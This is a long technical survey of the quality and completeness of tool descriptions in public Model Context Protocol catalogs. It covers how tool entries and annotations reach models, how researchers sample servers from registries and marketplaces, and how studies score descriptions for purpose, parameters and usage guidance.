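# Quality and completeness of tool descriptions in public agent tool catalogs

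## What an agent is told about a tool before using it

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching a database, booking a room or sending an email. The model itself produces only text, so every action depends on a *tool*, which is ordinary software that another program runs at the model's request. The model learns what a tool does from a short entry containing a name, a description, a list of parameters and sometimes a few labels about the tool's behavior. Developers publish thousands of these entries in open catalogs, and many are poor. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found at least one weakness in the descriptions of 97.1% of the 856 tools it examined.

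### Function calling

Function calling connects a language model to software. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the process into five steps. First, the developer's application sends the model a user's question and a list of functions. If one of them would help, the model returns a structured request containing the function's name and a value for each parameter, such as `get_weather` and "Paris" for a question about the weather in Paris. The application then runs the code and sends back the output, and the model writes its answer or makes another call.

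The model receives the list of functions as text. OpenAI inserts the list into the system message, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, and Anthropic's *Define tools* describes the same arrangement for the Claude models. A tool's description is therefore part of the prompt, and its wording steers the model much as any other instruction would. On every request, the description also counts against the amount of text the model can take in at once, and the developer pays for it.

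Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and asks developers for at least three or four sentences per tool. OpenAI also asks for clear and detailed descriptions, but it advises developers who run short of space to trim them where possible, or to let the model search for rarely used tools and load their entries on demand. To judge whether an entry is good enough, OpenAI suggests asking whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the text the model has.

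### One request through the Model Context Protocol

With function calling alone, developers usually write the tool descriptions for their own application and can look at the code behind each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic proposed and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have since adopted, separates the tools from the application that uses them. Programs called *servers* offer the tools. The *host application*, which is the program the user works in, connects to servers, runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls to them. A server written once can work with many hosts, but the host's developers then rely on descriptions written by people they don't know.

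Hasan and colleagues illustrate the process with a user who asks for Apple's third-quarter income in 2025:

1. The host sends each connected server a `tools/list` message, and the server replies with an entry for every tool it offers.
2. The host places those entries in the model's context, next to the user's question.
3. The model picks `get_financial_statement` and fills in two arguments, the ticker `AAPL` and the statement type `quarterly_income_statement`.
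4. The host sends the server a `tools/call` message with that name and those arguments. The server runs its code and returns the result.
5. The host passes the result to the model, which writes the answer.

Between the third and fourth steps, the host can stop and ask the user whether to proceed. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that hosts show the user a tool's inputs before sending them.

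The tool's code never appears in this exchange. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, put the point formally. They write a tool as four parts,

$$t_i = \langle name_i,\ desc_i,\ schema_i,\ impl_i \rangle$$

where $impl_i$ is the code. The model has access only to the first three, which together form the metadata $\mathcal{M}_i$. Given a user's query $q$, it selects the tool with the highest $P(t_i \mid q, \mathcal{M}_i)$. The formula is best read as a statement of what the choice can rest on. If two servers run identical code under different descriptions, only the published text can separate them.

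Wang and colleagues derive two selection failures from this setup. The model may not select the right tool because its description is too vague, or may select a wrong one because that tool's description is too general. A model can also select the right tool but lack information about what the call will do besides return an answer.

That last problem concerns *side effects*, which are any changes a call makes, or any data it sends out, beyond returning an answer. Looking up a share price has no notable side effects, but cancelling a meeting changes a calendar and may send email to a dozen people. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) treats the description as the contract visible to the model and recommends that developers disclose side effects there.

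### One tool, two entries

The *tool entry* is everything a model can be shown about a tool before calling it: the name, the free-text *description*, the *input schema* (a machine-readable list of parameters with their types) and any *annotations* (optional true-or-false hints about behavior). The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also allows a display title, icons and a schema for the output. Its formal definition requires only the name and the input schema, so a server can leave the description out and still conform.

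Here is an invented entry for a tool that cancels meeting-room bookings, in a poor version:

```json
{
  "name": "cancel",
  "description": "Cancel a booking.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "id": { "type": "string" },
      "all": { "type": "boolean" }
    },
    "required": ["id"]
  }
}
```

And here is a good version for a tool that does exactly the same thing:

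```json
{
  "name": "cancel_room_booking",
  "description": "Cancels a meeting-room booking and frees the room. Use only when the user wants the meeting called off; to change its time, use move_room_booking. Emails a cancellation notice to every attendee, including people outside the company. There is no way to restore a cancelled booking. Cancelling it again has no effect. Returns the number of notices sent.",
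  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "booking_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Booking ID from find_room_bookings, e.g. bk_4821."
      },
      "whole_series": {
        "type": "boolean",
        "default": false,
        "description": "For repeating meetings: true cancels all future dates, false cancels only this one."
      }
    },
    "required": ["booking_id"]
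  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

The poor version is accurate, but its name could also refer to cancelling an order or a subscription, which matters when a host has loaded tools from several servers. Its description states only the action. If a user asks to move Thursday's meeting to Friday, a model with only this entry could reasonably cancel the booking and make a new one, which would send every attendee a cancellation notice. The good description helps prevent this by naming the tool to use for a change of time and by mentioning the emails.

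The schemas differ in a similar way. The poor one gives the type of each value but doesn't explain what it means. A model can infer that `id` is text and `all` is true or false, but not whose ID is meant or whether `all` covers every date in a series or every booking the user has.

Hasan and colleagues describe a comparable case using two published entries for a Yahoo Finance tool. The original entry mentions "start and end" but doesn't list them as parameters or give a date format. In their scenario, a model asked about last March uses the broad `period` parameter instead and downloads several years of prices. A modified version of the server lists `start_date` and `end_date` with the format yyyy-mm-dd, so the model fetches only the dates it needs.

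The specification's example tools, which developers may copy, mostly have brief descriptions. One is described only as "Add two numbers" and has two unexplained parameters, `a` and `b`. That is enough for addition, but it is much shorter than the three or four sentences Anthropic recommends.

### The four annotations

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines four behavioral annotations. The meanings and defaults below come from the protocol's formal definition. The last column draws on a March 2026 post by the protocol's maintainers on how hosts can use the annotations.

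| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | Possible use by a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; when false, it only adds | true | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
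| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

The second and third annotations apply only to tools that are not read-only. All four defaults are cautious. A tool with no annotations is assumed to change things, possibly destructively, to be unsafe to call twice, and to reach the outside world.

Those defaults are right on three counts out of four for the invented cancellation tool, so the labels add little. Labels would add much more to `find_room_bookings`, a harmless lookup that also counts as possibly destructive without them. A host therefore can't tell dangerous tools from safe ones when labels are missing. Only 325 of the 1,856 tools in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) carried any annotations, so a host that followed the defaults strictly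 would interrupt the user constantly. The maintainers say hosts vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

The annotations are also coarse. `openWorldHint` is true both for a tool that fetches a web page and for one that emails a file to a stranger, although only the second is meant to send the user's data to someone else.

Nothing in the protocol prevents a publisher from labeling a tool read-only when its code deletes files. The specification therefore requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the formal definition adds that hosts should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. This unreliability was the main objection when annotations were first discussed, and Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what a host could do with a flag it could not trust. The compromise was to call every annotation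 a hint and let each host decide how much weight to give it. The publisher also writes the tool's description, so the description is open to the same doubt.

MCP's annotations may not reach the model. For a developer's own tool, the main fields Anthropic documents are the name, description, input schema and optional example inputs. OpenAI's list is much the same, and neither list has a field for the annotations. Unless the host copies them into the text sent to the model, only the host receives them. If a side effect appears in the annotations but not in the description, the model may therefore have no information about it when deciding whether to call the tool.

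Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the annotations in the current revision of the specification, from 28 July 2026, and the defaults match those in the maintainers' March post. Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open at the time of that post. The revision loosens the input schema, which can now express conditions such as "give either an ID or a name". It also stops servers from varying their tool list from one connection to the next, though the list may still depend on the user's permissions and may change over time. Anyone collecting entries for a survey could therefore get different lists from the same server with different credentials or on different days.

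### Where descriptions come from

Some developers write descriptions by hand with the model in mind, but many toolkits make it easier to generate them from existing code. According to the Model Context Protocol guide *Tools*, a developer using the official Python toolkit turns an existing function into a tool by adding one line above it. The toolkit takes the tool's name from the function's name, its description from the docstring (the comment at the top of the function) and its input schema from the types in the code. The guide's first example has the description "Search the catalog by title or author." and two parameters with no explanation. Developers have to add parameter explanations and annotations themselves. FastMCP, another Python framework, also takes parameter explanations from the docstring if it contains them.

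Copying docstrings into tool entries is convenient for the toolkit, but it changes the audience. Programmers write docstrings for other programmers, who can read the function underneath. A docstring can leave out that a function sends an email because those readers can see the line that sends it, but a model reading the tool entry cannot. Wang and colleagues describe the general habit as "code-first, description-last".

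A third method starts from a web API, the interface through which programs use an online service. Many APIs come with an OpenAPI document, a machine-readable list of every operation. FastMCP can convert this document into a server, by default with one tool per operation, and takes tool names and descriptions from the API's documentation. mcp-use, a similar toolkit, builds each description from the operation's summary, longer description and URL pattern. *From REST to MCP* (2025) found that most official MCP servers wrap web APIs, and that a substantial share of their tools correspond one-to-one to an API operation. FastMCP's documentation warns that models perform significantly better with servers designed and curated by people than with converted ones, and recommends conversion for prototypes.

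### Who can publish, and where

Anyone can publish an MCP server. Wang and colleagues count more than ten thousand public servers across GitHub and directories such as MCP.so, Glama, PulseMCP and Smithery. Independent developers and research teams wrote most of them, but companies such as Slack also publish servers for their own products.

There is also an official registry, backed by Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft and still in preview at the end of November 2026. To list a server there, publishers must prove that they control a GitHub account or an internet domain, and the account name or domain becomes part of the server's name. In the Model Context Protocol's publishing instructions, for example, a user called alice lists a weather server as `io.github.alice/weather-server`. The check establishes who published a server but does not test whether its descriptions are accurate.

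Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the registry as a store of metadata that records where to find a server and how to start it. The code stays on package sites such as npm and PyPI. The registry leaves security scanning to those sites and to the marketplaces that copy its listings. Hosts get the tool entries from the server through `tools/list`, so a publisher can reword a description after the server is listed in a catalog.

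## Choosing which tools to survey

A figure for the quality of tool descriptions applies only to the tools whose entries the researchers could read. The official registry can't supply those entries, since Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found no tool definitions in any of 72,606 registry records from August 2026. Researchers therefore pick a list of servers, called the *sampling frame*, then get the tool entries by connecting to each server while it runs or reading its source code, and they lose servers at both steps.

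### Where to find servers

The official registry is a convenient sampling frame because anyone can download it in full, but it grows so fast that a survey needs to give the exact date of its data. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports growth from 3,510 to 18,966 servers in 89 days. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, a gain of about 195 a day.

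A download can also stop too early. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports 29 remote servers, which run on someone else's machine and are reached over the internet, as the registry's complete population. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, found 9,234 in July. The registry supplies records 100 at a time, and Kraishan found a remote address in 35.9% of records, so one page would contain a few dozen remote servers. An interrupted download could therefore explain the count of 29. Afsar's script guards against this by recording whether each download reached the end.

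Third-party marketplaces list servers that the registry lacks, and their listings differ considerably. Wang and colleagues found only 862 servers common to MCP.so, PulseMCP and Glama, while 3,494 appeared only on MCP.so. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) drew on 17 marketplaces, including one run by the Chinese company Baidu with about 45,000 listings. In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), Guo, Hao and colleagues collected 17,630 listings but could confirm only 8,401 as valid projects.

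The largest census so far is by Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), who were looking for advertising in tool results for *Ads for Agents*. They searched 41 directories, as well as package sites, configuration files on GitHub and the public logs of web security certificates, where they looked for hostnames containing "mcp". In November 2026 they found 332,130 remote addresses. Of these, 101,363 answered without a login, and 98,542 offered at least one tool, with 1,179,788 tools in total. The registry had listed a remote address for only about 13,200 servers in August, so it probably omits most of what is online. This comparison is rough because the census counts every address as a server, so the same software running at fifty addresses counts fifty times. The census also has gaps because thirteen directories block automated crawling, including PulseMCP, which lists 21,587 servers.

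On GitHub, it is hard to tell serious projects from experiments. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, searched for 24 MCP-related terms and found 148,919 repositories, many of which use MCP servers but don't provide one. They removed empty and inactive projects, then kept those with at least three stars (GitHub's bookmarks), three contributors or 50 commits (saved changes), which left 33,319. Requiring all three criteria would have left 3,703.

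Popularity filters exclude an especially large share of a server catalog. The median server Kraishan examined has one star. Chidambaram and colleagues report that the 116 official servers studied in *From REST to MCP* all had at least ten stars, so that paper's findings describe an unusually visible group.

### Entries, servers and tools

The registry snapshot that Trofimov and Novikov took on 27 July 2026 contained 59,625 entries but only 18,688 distinct servers. The registry keeps a separate record for each version a developer publishes, and one server in Kraishan's data had 1,159 of them. About 59% of servers had only one version. A survey that scored every entry would give the most weight to developers who release most often, so Trofimov and Novikov kept only the latest version of each server.

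Marketplace counts shrink for a different reason. Several marketplaces list the same project, and developers copy one another's code. *MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 129,059 listings from eight directories and reduced them to 56,053 servers. It first matched repository addresses, then grouped servers with very similar code and configuration files and kept one from each group. Its count is therefore stricter than the registry's, in which near-identical servers with different names count separately.

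The next choice is whether to report a percentage of servers or of tools. The 195 working servers in Afsar's sample offered 2,766 tools. The median server had eight, but one had 300 and another 122, so those two supplied 15% of the total. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools. Reporting both percentages is safest, because a percentage of tools can reflect the habits of a few prolific publishers, and a percentage of servers gives a one-tool experiment the same weight as a large company's product.

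Tools from the same server are also usually not independent observations, because they tend to share an author. In Afsar's sample, every server that had tools put safety labels on all of them or on none. For questions about safety labels, the effective sample size is therefore much closer to 194 servers than to 2,766 tools.

Neither percentage shows what agents encounter, because that depends on which servers people use. Smithery, a marketplace that also hosts servers, publishes a use count for each one. *Characterizing Network Centralization* used those counts to pick 50 servers from the top of the ranking, 50 from rank 201 onward and 50 from rank 1,001 onward. This guarantees that the sample includes little-used servers, but an average over all 150 would not describe the typical server or the typical call unless the researchers reweighted the three groups.

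### A random draw of 400 servers

Most researchers who need running servers choose ones they expect to run. Afsar set out to measure how much they miss by doing this. The sampling frame was the 7,258 active servers in the registry on 22 August 2026 that install from npm, the main site for JavaScript packages, and run on the user's own computer. A script drew 400 at random, using a published seed so that others can repeat the draw.

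Afsar's software then launched each server once, attempted the protocol's opening exchange (the *handshake*) and requested the tool list. It did not supply credentials, make repairs or retry.

| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Started and completed the handshake | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed to start | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

Servers that failed to start were nearly three times as common as those that were unreachable because of a missing password or key, the usual explanation. Some of the 150 may work for other users. Each server was tried only once, so a temporary network fault counts as a failure, which is why Afsar treats 48.8% as a lower bound. Wu and colleagues also list missing configuration and file paths that exist only on the developer's machine among the common causes of failure. A user who read the setup instructions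 might be able to supply the missing configuration.

Afsar ran the same test on 24 well-known servers chosen by hand, and 16 of them (66.7%) started. Twenty-four servers are too few to support Afsar's claim that the gap of 17.9 percentage points between the two samples is the size of the error that hand-picking introduces. A standard 95% confidence interval around 16 out of 24 runs from about 47% to 82%, which includes the random draw's result. Still, one would expect hand-picked servers to do better, and they also looked better on safety labels, which were missing from 41.5% of their tools, against 58.8% in the random draw.

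### How much of the registry a survey covers

The share of a registry that a survey can speak for is the product of two fractions:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{servers in the frame}}{\text{servers in the registry}} \times \frac{\text{servers that yield tools}}{\text{servers tried}}$$

Afsar's frame was a slice of the registry, since locally run npm servers made up 7,414 of its 24,135 servers, or 30.7%, including those not marked active. Of the servers drawn from that slice, 48.8% ran. Multiplying the two gives about 15%, so what Afsar found out about descriptions and labels applies to roughly one registered server in seven. The same calculation for two other surveys gives:

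| Survey | Share of registry in frame | Share yielding tools | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afsar, local npm servers | 30.7% | 48.8% | about 15% |
| Trofimov and Novikov, remote servers | 49.4% | 52.4% | about 26% |
| Kraishan, source code | 66.3% | about 32% | about 22% |

Trofimov and Novikov queried all 9,234 remote servers in their snapshot and got tools from 4,838. Another 4,318 failed to connect, 74 timed out and four returned an empty list. They left out the other 9,454 servers because testing those would have meant running strangers' code.

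Kraishan's last two figures are estimates that assume servers are spread evenly over repositories. Kraishan obtained code for 14,353 of 21,643 servers but recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories involved.

The two live surveys cover almost entirely different servers, since only about 5% of registered servers offer both a local package and a remote address. Even ignoring the four weeks between their snapshots, the two surveys together would cover well under half the registry. Neither includes local servers that install from anywhere other than npm, such as the Python site PyPI. Afsar's counts imply that there are roughly 4,300 of those. The number of local npm servers grew by 1,610 between July and August, but their share of the registry fell from 35.1% to 30.7% because the number of remote servers grew faster.

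Live surveys miss servers that require credentials, which is a more worrying gap for anyone interested in side effects. These servers account for 159,724 addresses, or 48%, in Pouryousef and colleagues' census. A server usually requires credentials because it acts on someone's account, as the room-booking server in the earlier example would. Live surveys therefore probably miss a large share of the tools that can send messages, spend money or delete records.

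The size of this gap in the official registry is unclear. Trofimov and Novikov also queried servers that declare a login requirement, and none that responded refused to list their tools for lack of a login. However, Trofimov and Novikov did not sort the 4,318 failed connections by cause.

### Repairing servers that do not start

A survey can recover some of the lost servers by fixing them. Wu and colleagues built the first version of the MCPZoo collection this way in December 2025. An AI agent reads a server's code, works out what other software it needs and writes instructions for building a self-contained copy. If the build fails, the agent reads the error log, changes the instructions and tries again, up to a set limit. A server enters the working collection only if the copy runs and returns its tool list.

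Of the 56,053 distinct servers in that release, 16,356 passed, or 29%. By July 2026 the same group had a more elaborate repair system with several agents. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An et al., 2026) reports 64,611 distinct servers, of which more than 37,288 ran, or about 58%. The collection also changed between the releases, so better repair may not account for the whole increase. Still, such a large rise within seven months suggests that the share of working servers in MCPZoo depends heavily on how hard the researchers try to get them running.

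Afsar's 48.8% therefore measures what a user gets from a published package without any help, while MCPZoo's 58% measures how much public code a determined engineer could get running. For a survey of descriptions, repairing servers has the clear advantage of bringing in text that a single launch would miss, but it also adds abandoned servers whose descriptions no agent will read unless someone else repairs them too. A survey that uses repaired servers should report separately on those that ran without repair, so that readers can see whether neglected code also comes with worse descriptions.

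### Live queries and source code

Asking a running server for its tools returns the text a model would receive. This text is the best evidence of what an agent is told about the tools, but it can be collected only while the server is running. Afsar cites a finding by Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, that 41.6% of confirmed internet-facing servers had disappeared three days later. Repeated checks help distinguish brief outages from abandoned services. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tested remote servers from 1,869 repositories every week for three months.

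Researchers can read a server's source code without running it, even when the server is down. They also need the code to check whether a description is accurate. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a security study, uses source code to cover 90,200 tools from 10,121 servers. The main difficulty is finding the descriptions. In Python alone, a developer can put one in the docstring or pass it as a separate value when registering the tool. A scanner that checks only one of these places will report some descriptions as missing even though a live client would receive them.

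Wang and colleagues kept adding registration styles to their scanner until they found no more, ending with eleven across several programming languages. They skipped up to 1,678 servers whose developers had each devised their own method. Kraishan read at most 40 files per repository, which may be one reason two thirds of the repositories yielded no tools. The code on GitHub can also be newer or older than the version people run, and whoever operates a server can change its settings.

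*MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset of 284,845 tool records that can be used to compare methods. Each record is marked as coming from either a live query or the directory Glama, so the same tool can appear once as observed and once as advertised. The paper warns that a server without tool records may still have tools, because the query may have failed or never taken place.

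The main surveys compare as follows. Dates are for data collection unless marked as publication dates.

| Survey | Date | Source of servers | Size | Source of tool entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | March, probably 2025 | GitHub and four marketplaces | 10,831 servers | Source code |
| Tounoussi and colleagues | June 2026 | Directories, package sites, code search | 78,302 candidate projects; 284,845 tool records | Live queries and Glama |
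| Chen and colleagues | Published July 2026 | Public code repositories | 64,611 servers, over 37,288 running | Live queries after repair |
| Trofimov and Novikov | July 2026 | Official registry, remote servers | 4,838 servers; 98,291 tools | Live queries |
| Kraishan | August 2026 | Official registry | 14,353 servers; 69,027 tools | Source code |
| Afsar | August 2026 | Official registry, random local npm servers | 195 of 400 servers; 2,766 tools | Live queries, no repair |
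| Pouryousef and colleagues | November 2026 | Directories, package sites, certificate logs, GitHub | 98,542 servers; 1,179,788 tools | Live queries |
| *Agent Smith in Action* | Published November 2026 | Public code repositories | 10,121 servers; 90,200 tools | Source code |

Wang and colleagues published in February 2026 but collected servers only up to 27 March, probably in 2025. That was four months after the protocol's release and before the official registry's earliest record. Their study is among the most detailed on description quality, but it covers the protocol's early servers. The far larger census from November 2026 was designed to find advertisements and did not score the descriptions for quality.

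## Scoring the text for purpose, parameters and usage guidance

Two papers from February 2026 used language models to judge tool descriptions. Hasan and colleagues had three models grade the descriptions of 856 tools on six qualities. Wang and colleagues had one model look for faults in the tools of 10,831 servers and sort the faults into categories. Both papers call the weaknesses *description smells*, after the programming term "code smell", which means a pattern that often leads to trouble but isn't an error in itself. The papers' figures differ widely, largely because they counted different things.

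### Six components and three jurors

Hasan and colleagues first worked out what a tool description should contain. They started with Anthropic's guidance and used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI agent that searches the web and summarizes what it finds, to look for other advice. It returned 15 sources, including tutorials, blog posts, Reddit discussions and three research articles. Two of the researchers separately read these and listed the elements each source recommended. Their lists had an average overlap of 0.92, where 1 means identical.

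The six components are purpose, usage guidelines, limitations, parameter explanation, examples, and length and completeness. Nine of the 15 sources mentioned purpose and eight mentioned parameters, but only four mentioned usage guidelines and two mentioned limitations.

The jurors were GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen3-30B-A3B, three small models from different companies. Each juror used the same written rubric to score each component of every description from 1 to 5, with 3 as the lowest acceptable score. For purpose, a 3 means the text gives a basic explanation of the tool but lacks detail about its behavior, and a 2 means the explanation is vague or incomplete.

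A tool has a smell on a given component if the mean of its three scores is below 3:

$$\frac{s_1 + s_2 + s_3}{3} < 3$$

For example, the three jurors gave the tool `airbnb_search` scores of 3, 2 and 3 for purpose. The mean is about 2.7, so its purpose counts as unclear. All three gave `find_nearby_places` a 5, and it passed.

Because every score is a whole number, a tool passes only if its three scores add up to at least 9. Scores of 2, 3 and 3 would fail, even though two of the three jurors found the text acceptable. Scores of 2, 2 and 5 would pass, even though two jurors found the text too vague. A majority vote would reverse both results.

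Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold of 3 is subjective, but most tools would also have fallen below a slightly lower one. In a subset of 202 tools, the median scores before the researchers rewrote them were 1.0 for usage guidelines, limitations, parameters and examples. At least half the tools therefore got the lowest possible score from all three jurors on each of those components. The median for purpose was 2.0, also well below the threshold.

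### Results for 856 tools

For each smell, the table gives the share of tools that have it, what the rubric requires for a score of 3, and how well the jurors agreed.

| Component | Enough for a score of 3 | Juror agreement | Tools below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Vague or incomplete statement of limits | 0.84 | 89.8% |
| Usage guidelines | Context implied, no explicit boundaries | 0.85 | 89.3% |
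| Parameter explanation | Basic information, no effect on behavior given | 0.90 | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | Two to three sentences, somewhat complete | 0.76 | 79.1% |
| Examples | Even mix of description and examples | 0.62 | 77.9% |
| Purpose | Basic explanation of what the tool does | 0.82 | 56.0% |

The agreement figure is an intraclass correlation, which can be written as

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{tools}}{\sigma^2_{tools} + \sigma^2_{jurors} + \sigma^2_{error}}$$

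Here $\sigma^2_{tools}$ is the variation in scores due to real differences between tools, $\sigma^2_{jurors}$ is the variation due to some jurors being consistently harsher than others, and $\sigma^2_{error}$ is everything else. A value of 1 means the jurors always gave the same score. By the usual convention, values from 0.75 to 0.9 are good and values from 0.5 to 0.75 are moderate, so only the examples component is below the good range.

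These values describe the reliability of one juror, and an average of three is more reliable. The standard correction for averaging raises the value for examples from 0.62 to about 0.83. The jurors therefore applied the rubric consistently, but that doesn't show that the rubric is right. If an instruction is too harsh, three models that follow it will agree on scores that are too low. Hasan and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ones, arguing that models are the ones reading tool descriptions in practice. That is a reasonable argument for using models somewhere in the test, but a model may give a short description a low grade even if it can use the tool correctly from that description.

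Few tools did well on every component. Purpose was acceptable for 376 tools (44%), but only 89 of those also had acceptable usage guidelines. Requiring acceptable limitations as well reduced the number to 64, requiring parameters reduced it to 26, and requiring examples reduced it to 25, or 2.9% of all tools. The 2.9% is the paper's figure for tools free of smells. It leaves out length and completeness, so the share that would pass on all six components could be lower.

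Official servers did not score significantly better than community servers. Of the 103 servers, 23 were maintained by organizations such as GitHub, PayPal and Microsoft, and 80 by the wider open-source community. Hasan and colleagues compared the two groups' median scores on each component. The smallest p-value was 0.17 before correction for six comparisons, and all six were 1.00 after it. With only 23 official servers, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't show that the groups are equally good. It does suggest that a well-known publisher doesn't guarantee a full description. For example, PayPal's entire text for `create_invoice`, which the paper cites as a low scorer, is "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

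All these figures come from the paper's February version. The company blog MCP Playground reports a revision dated 31 May 2026 with the same sample of 856 tools on 103 servers. Those servers all came from four earlier studies that had used them to test agents, so they are not a random sample of what developers publish.

### Eighteen categories from 10,831 servers

Wang and colleagues did not start with a list of what a tool description should contain. They reviewed international standards for software quality, research on the documentation of programming interfaces, and advice from companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft. This gave them broad criteria such as accuracy, completeness and concision. They then looked for specific faults in the tools themselves, using the small OpenAI model GPT-4o mini to carry out a form of card sorting:

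1. The model reads a tool's description next to its code and lists any problems.
2. It compares each problem with the categories found so far.
3. If the problem is similar enough to an existing category, it joins that category. Otherwise it starts a new one.
4. The model moves on to the next tool.

The researchers then matched the categories to their criteria by hand and ended up with 18 categories under four headings: accuracy, functionality, information completeness and conciseness. They dropped four of the original criteria, including readability, which they considered more important for people than for models.

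This method can find faults that nobody thought to put in a rubric. Hasan and colleagues, for instance, have no separate component for return values, which became one of the larger categories here. But the categories depend partly on the order in which the model reads the tools and on how similar two problems must be to count as the same, and Wang and colleagues don't give the similarity threshold they used.

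Repeated tool names were the largest category. The next table gives the counts most directly related to parameters, return values, usage and side effects. The percentages are valid only if each count is a number of servers.

| Problem | Count | Share of 10,831 servers | Share of 8,434 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning given for a parameter | 3,449 | 31.8% | 40.9% |
| Return values not described | 3,093 | 28.6% | 36.7% |
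| No trigger conditions (when to use the tool) | 2,972 | 27.4% | 35.2% |
| Confusing trigger conditions | 1,583 | 14.6% | 18.8% |
| Parameters not described | 1,285 | 11.9% | 15.2% |
| Side effects missing | 773 | 7.1% | 9.2% |

The table has two columns of percentages because the scanner could not read every server. Wang and colleagues list 2,436 of the 10,831 servers as "Invalid" in their breakdown by programming language. Their scanner recognized how tools were registered on 8,434 servers. If the others yielded no descriptions, they could not have contributed any faults, and the higher percentages are fairer.

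A bigger difficulty is that the figures may not be counts of servers. The paper's introduction presents them that way, but the results section variously calls the units "cases", "instances" and "tools". The sorting procedure adds one to a category's tally for every problem it finds, which would make the figures counts of problems.

The percentages depend heavily on the unit counted. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* reports 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers, or about 8.7 per server. At that rate, 8,434 servers would have around 73,000 tools. If the 1,285 cases of undescribed parameters are tools, they would make up less than 2% of the total instead of 12% or 15%. The counts are best used to compare one problem with another, and quoting them as percentages of the ecosystem is risky.

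The exact counts also make the labels look more certain than they are. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and Wang and colleagues report no check of its labels against human ones. A model can usually tell whether a description mentions return values, but deciding that a developer has given the wrong meaning for a parameter is much harder, because the model has to follow what the code does with the value. The 3,449 cases of wrong parameter meanings would be the most alarming result in the table if they were correct, but they are among the most likely to contain errors.

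### Parameters explained in the input schema

The jury study found opaque parameters in 84.3% of tools, while about 12% of tools have no parameter descriptions at all. The figures differ partly because the first measures inadequate descriptions and the second measures missing ones. A parameter described only as "The ID" has a description, but not one that would help a model find the right ID. The jury study also graded parameters in a way that may have ignored good explanations.

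The description in the invented `cancel_room_booking` entry would probably score well on five of the six components. But the entry explains its two parameters only in the input schema, and the rubric assigns a score of 1 to parameters that are "not explained or only provided in schema form". Jurors who took this literally would give the entry a 1 for parameters, so it would count as having a smell, as 97.1% of tools did.

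The wording is ambiguous. It could apply only to schemas that list names and types without explaining them, and Hasan and colleagues describe the schema elsewhere as a source of names and types. Readers can't tell from the prevalence figures alone which reading the jurors followed. The location of the explanation makes little difference to a model choosing a tool, though, because the host sends the description and the schema together.

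*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* suggests that the schema contains most of the detail. The researchers connected to 100 servers chosen from the most-starred MCP projects on GitHub, collected entries for 1,856 tools, and graded each tool's description separately from its parameter explanations.

| Content | Tool description | Parameter explanations in the schema |
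|---|---|---|
| Empty or uninformative | 0.05% | 9.70% |
| Basic function only | 65.19% | 11.26% |
| Includes constraints, such as input requirements | 27.75% | 77.21% |
| Includes security restrictions | 7.00% | 1.83% |

Parameter explanations averaged about 100 tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes) per tool, compared with 55 for the description. A survey of descriptions alone would miss well over half the explanatory text. It would also miss most of the stated constraints, since about 79% of tools have a constraint or security restriction in the schema and only 35% have one in the description.

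These figures are for whole tools, so a tool with one well-explained parameter and four bare ones may still score well. Some of the 9.70% may be tools that take no parameters. Even so, the figure is close to the share that Wang and colleagues found without parameter descriptions, if they counted servers. Both figures suggest that parameter explanations are missing altogether in roughly one case in ten, and that a figure as high as 84% depends on a strict rule about what counts as an explanation or where it must appear.

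### A more lenient score

The directory Glama has its own scoring system, which can show how much the results depend on the rubric. *Tool Definition Quality Score (TDQS)* (punkpeye, 2026) announced the system in April and cited both February papers. A language model scores each tool from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, much as in the jury study. The main difference is that Glama's model grades the whole tool definition, including the schema and annotations.

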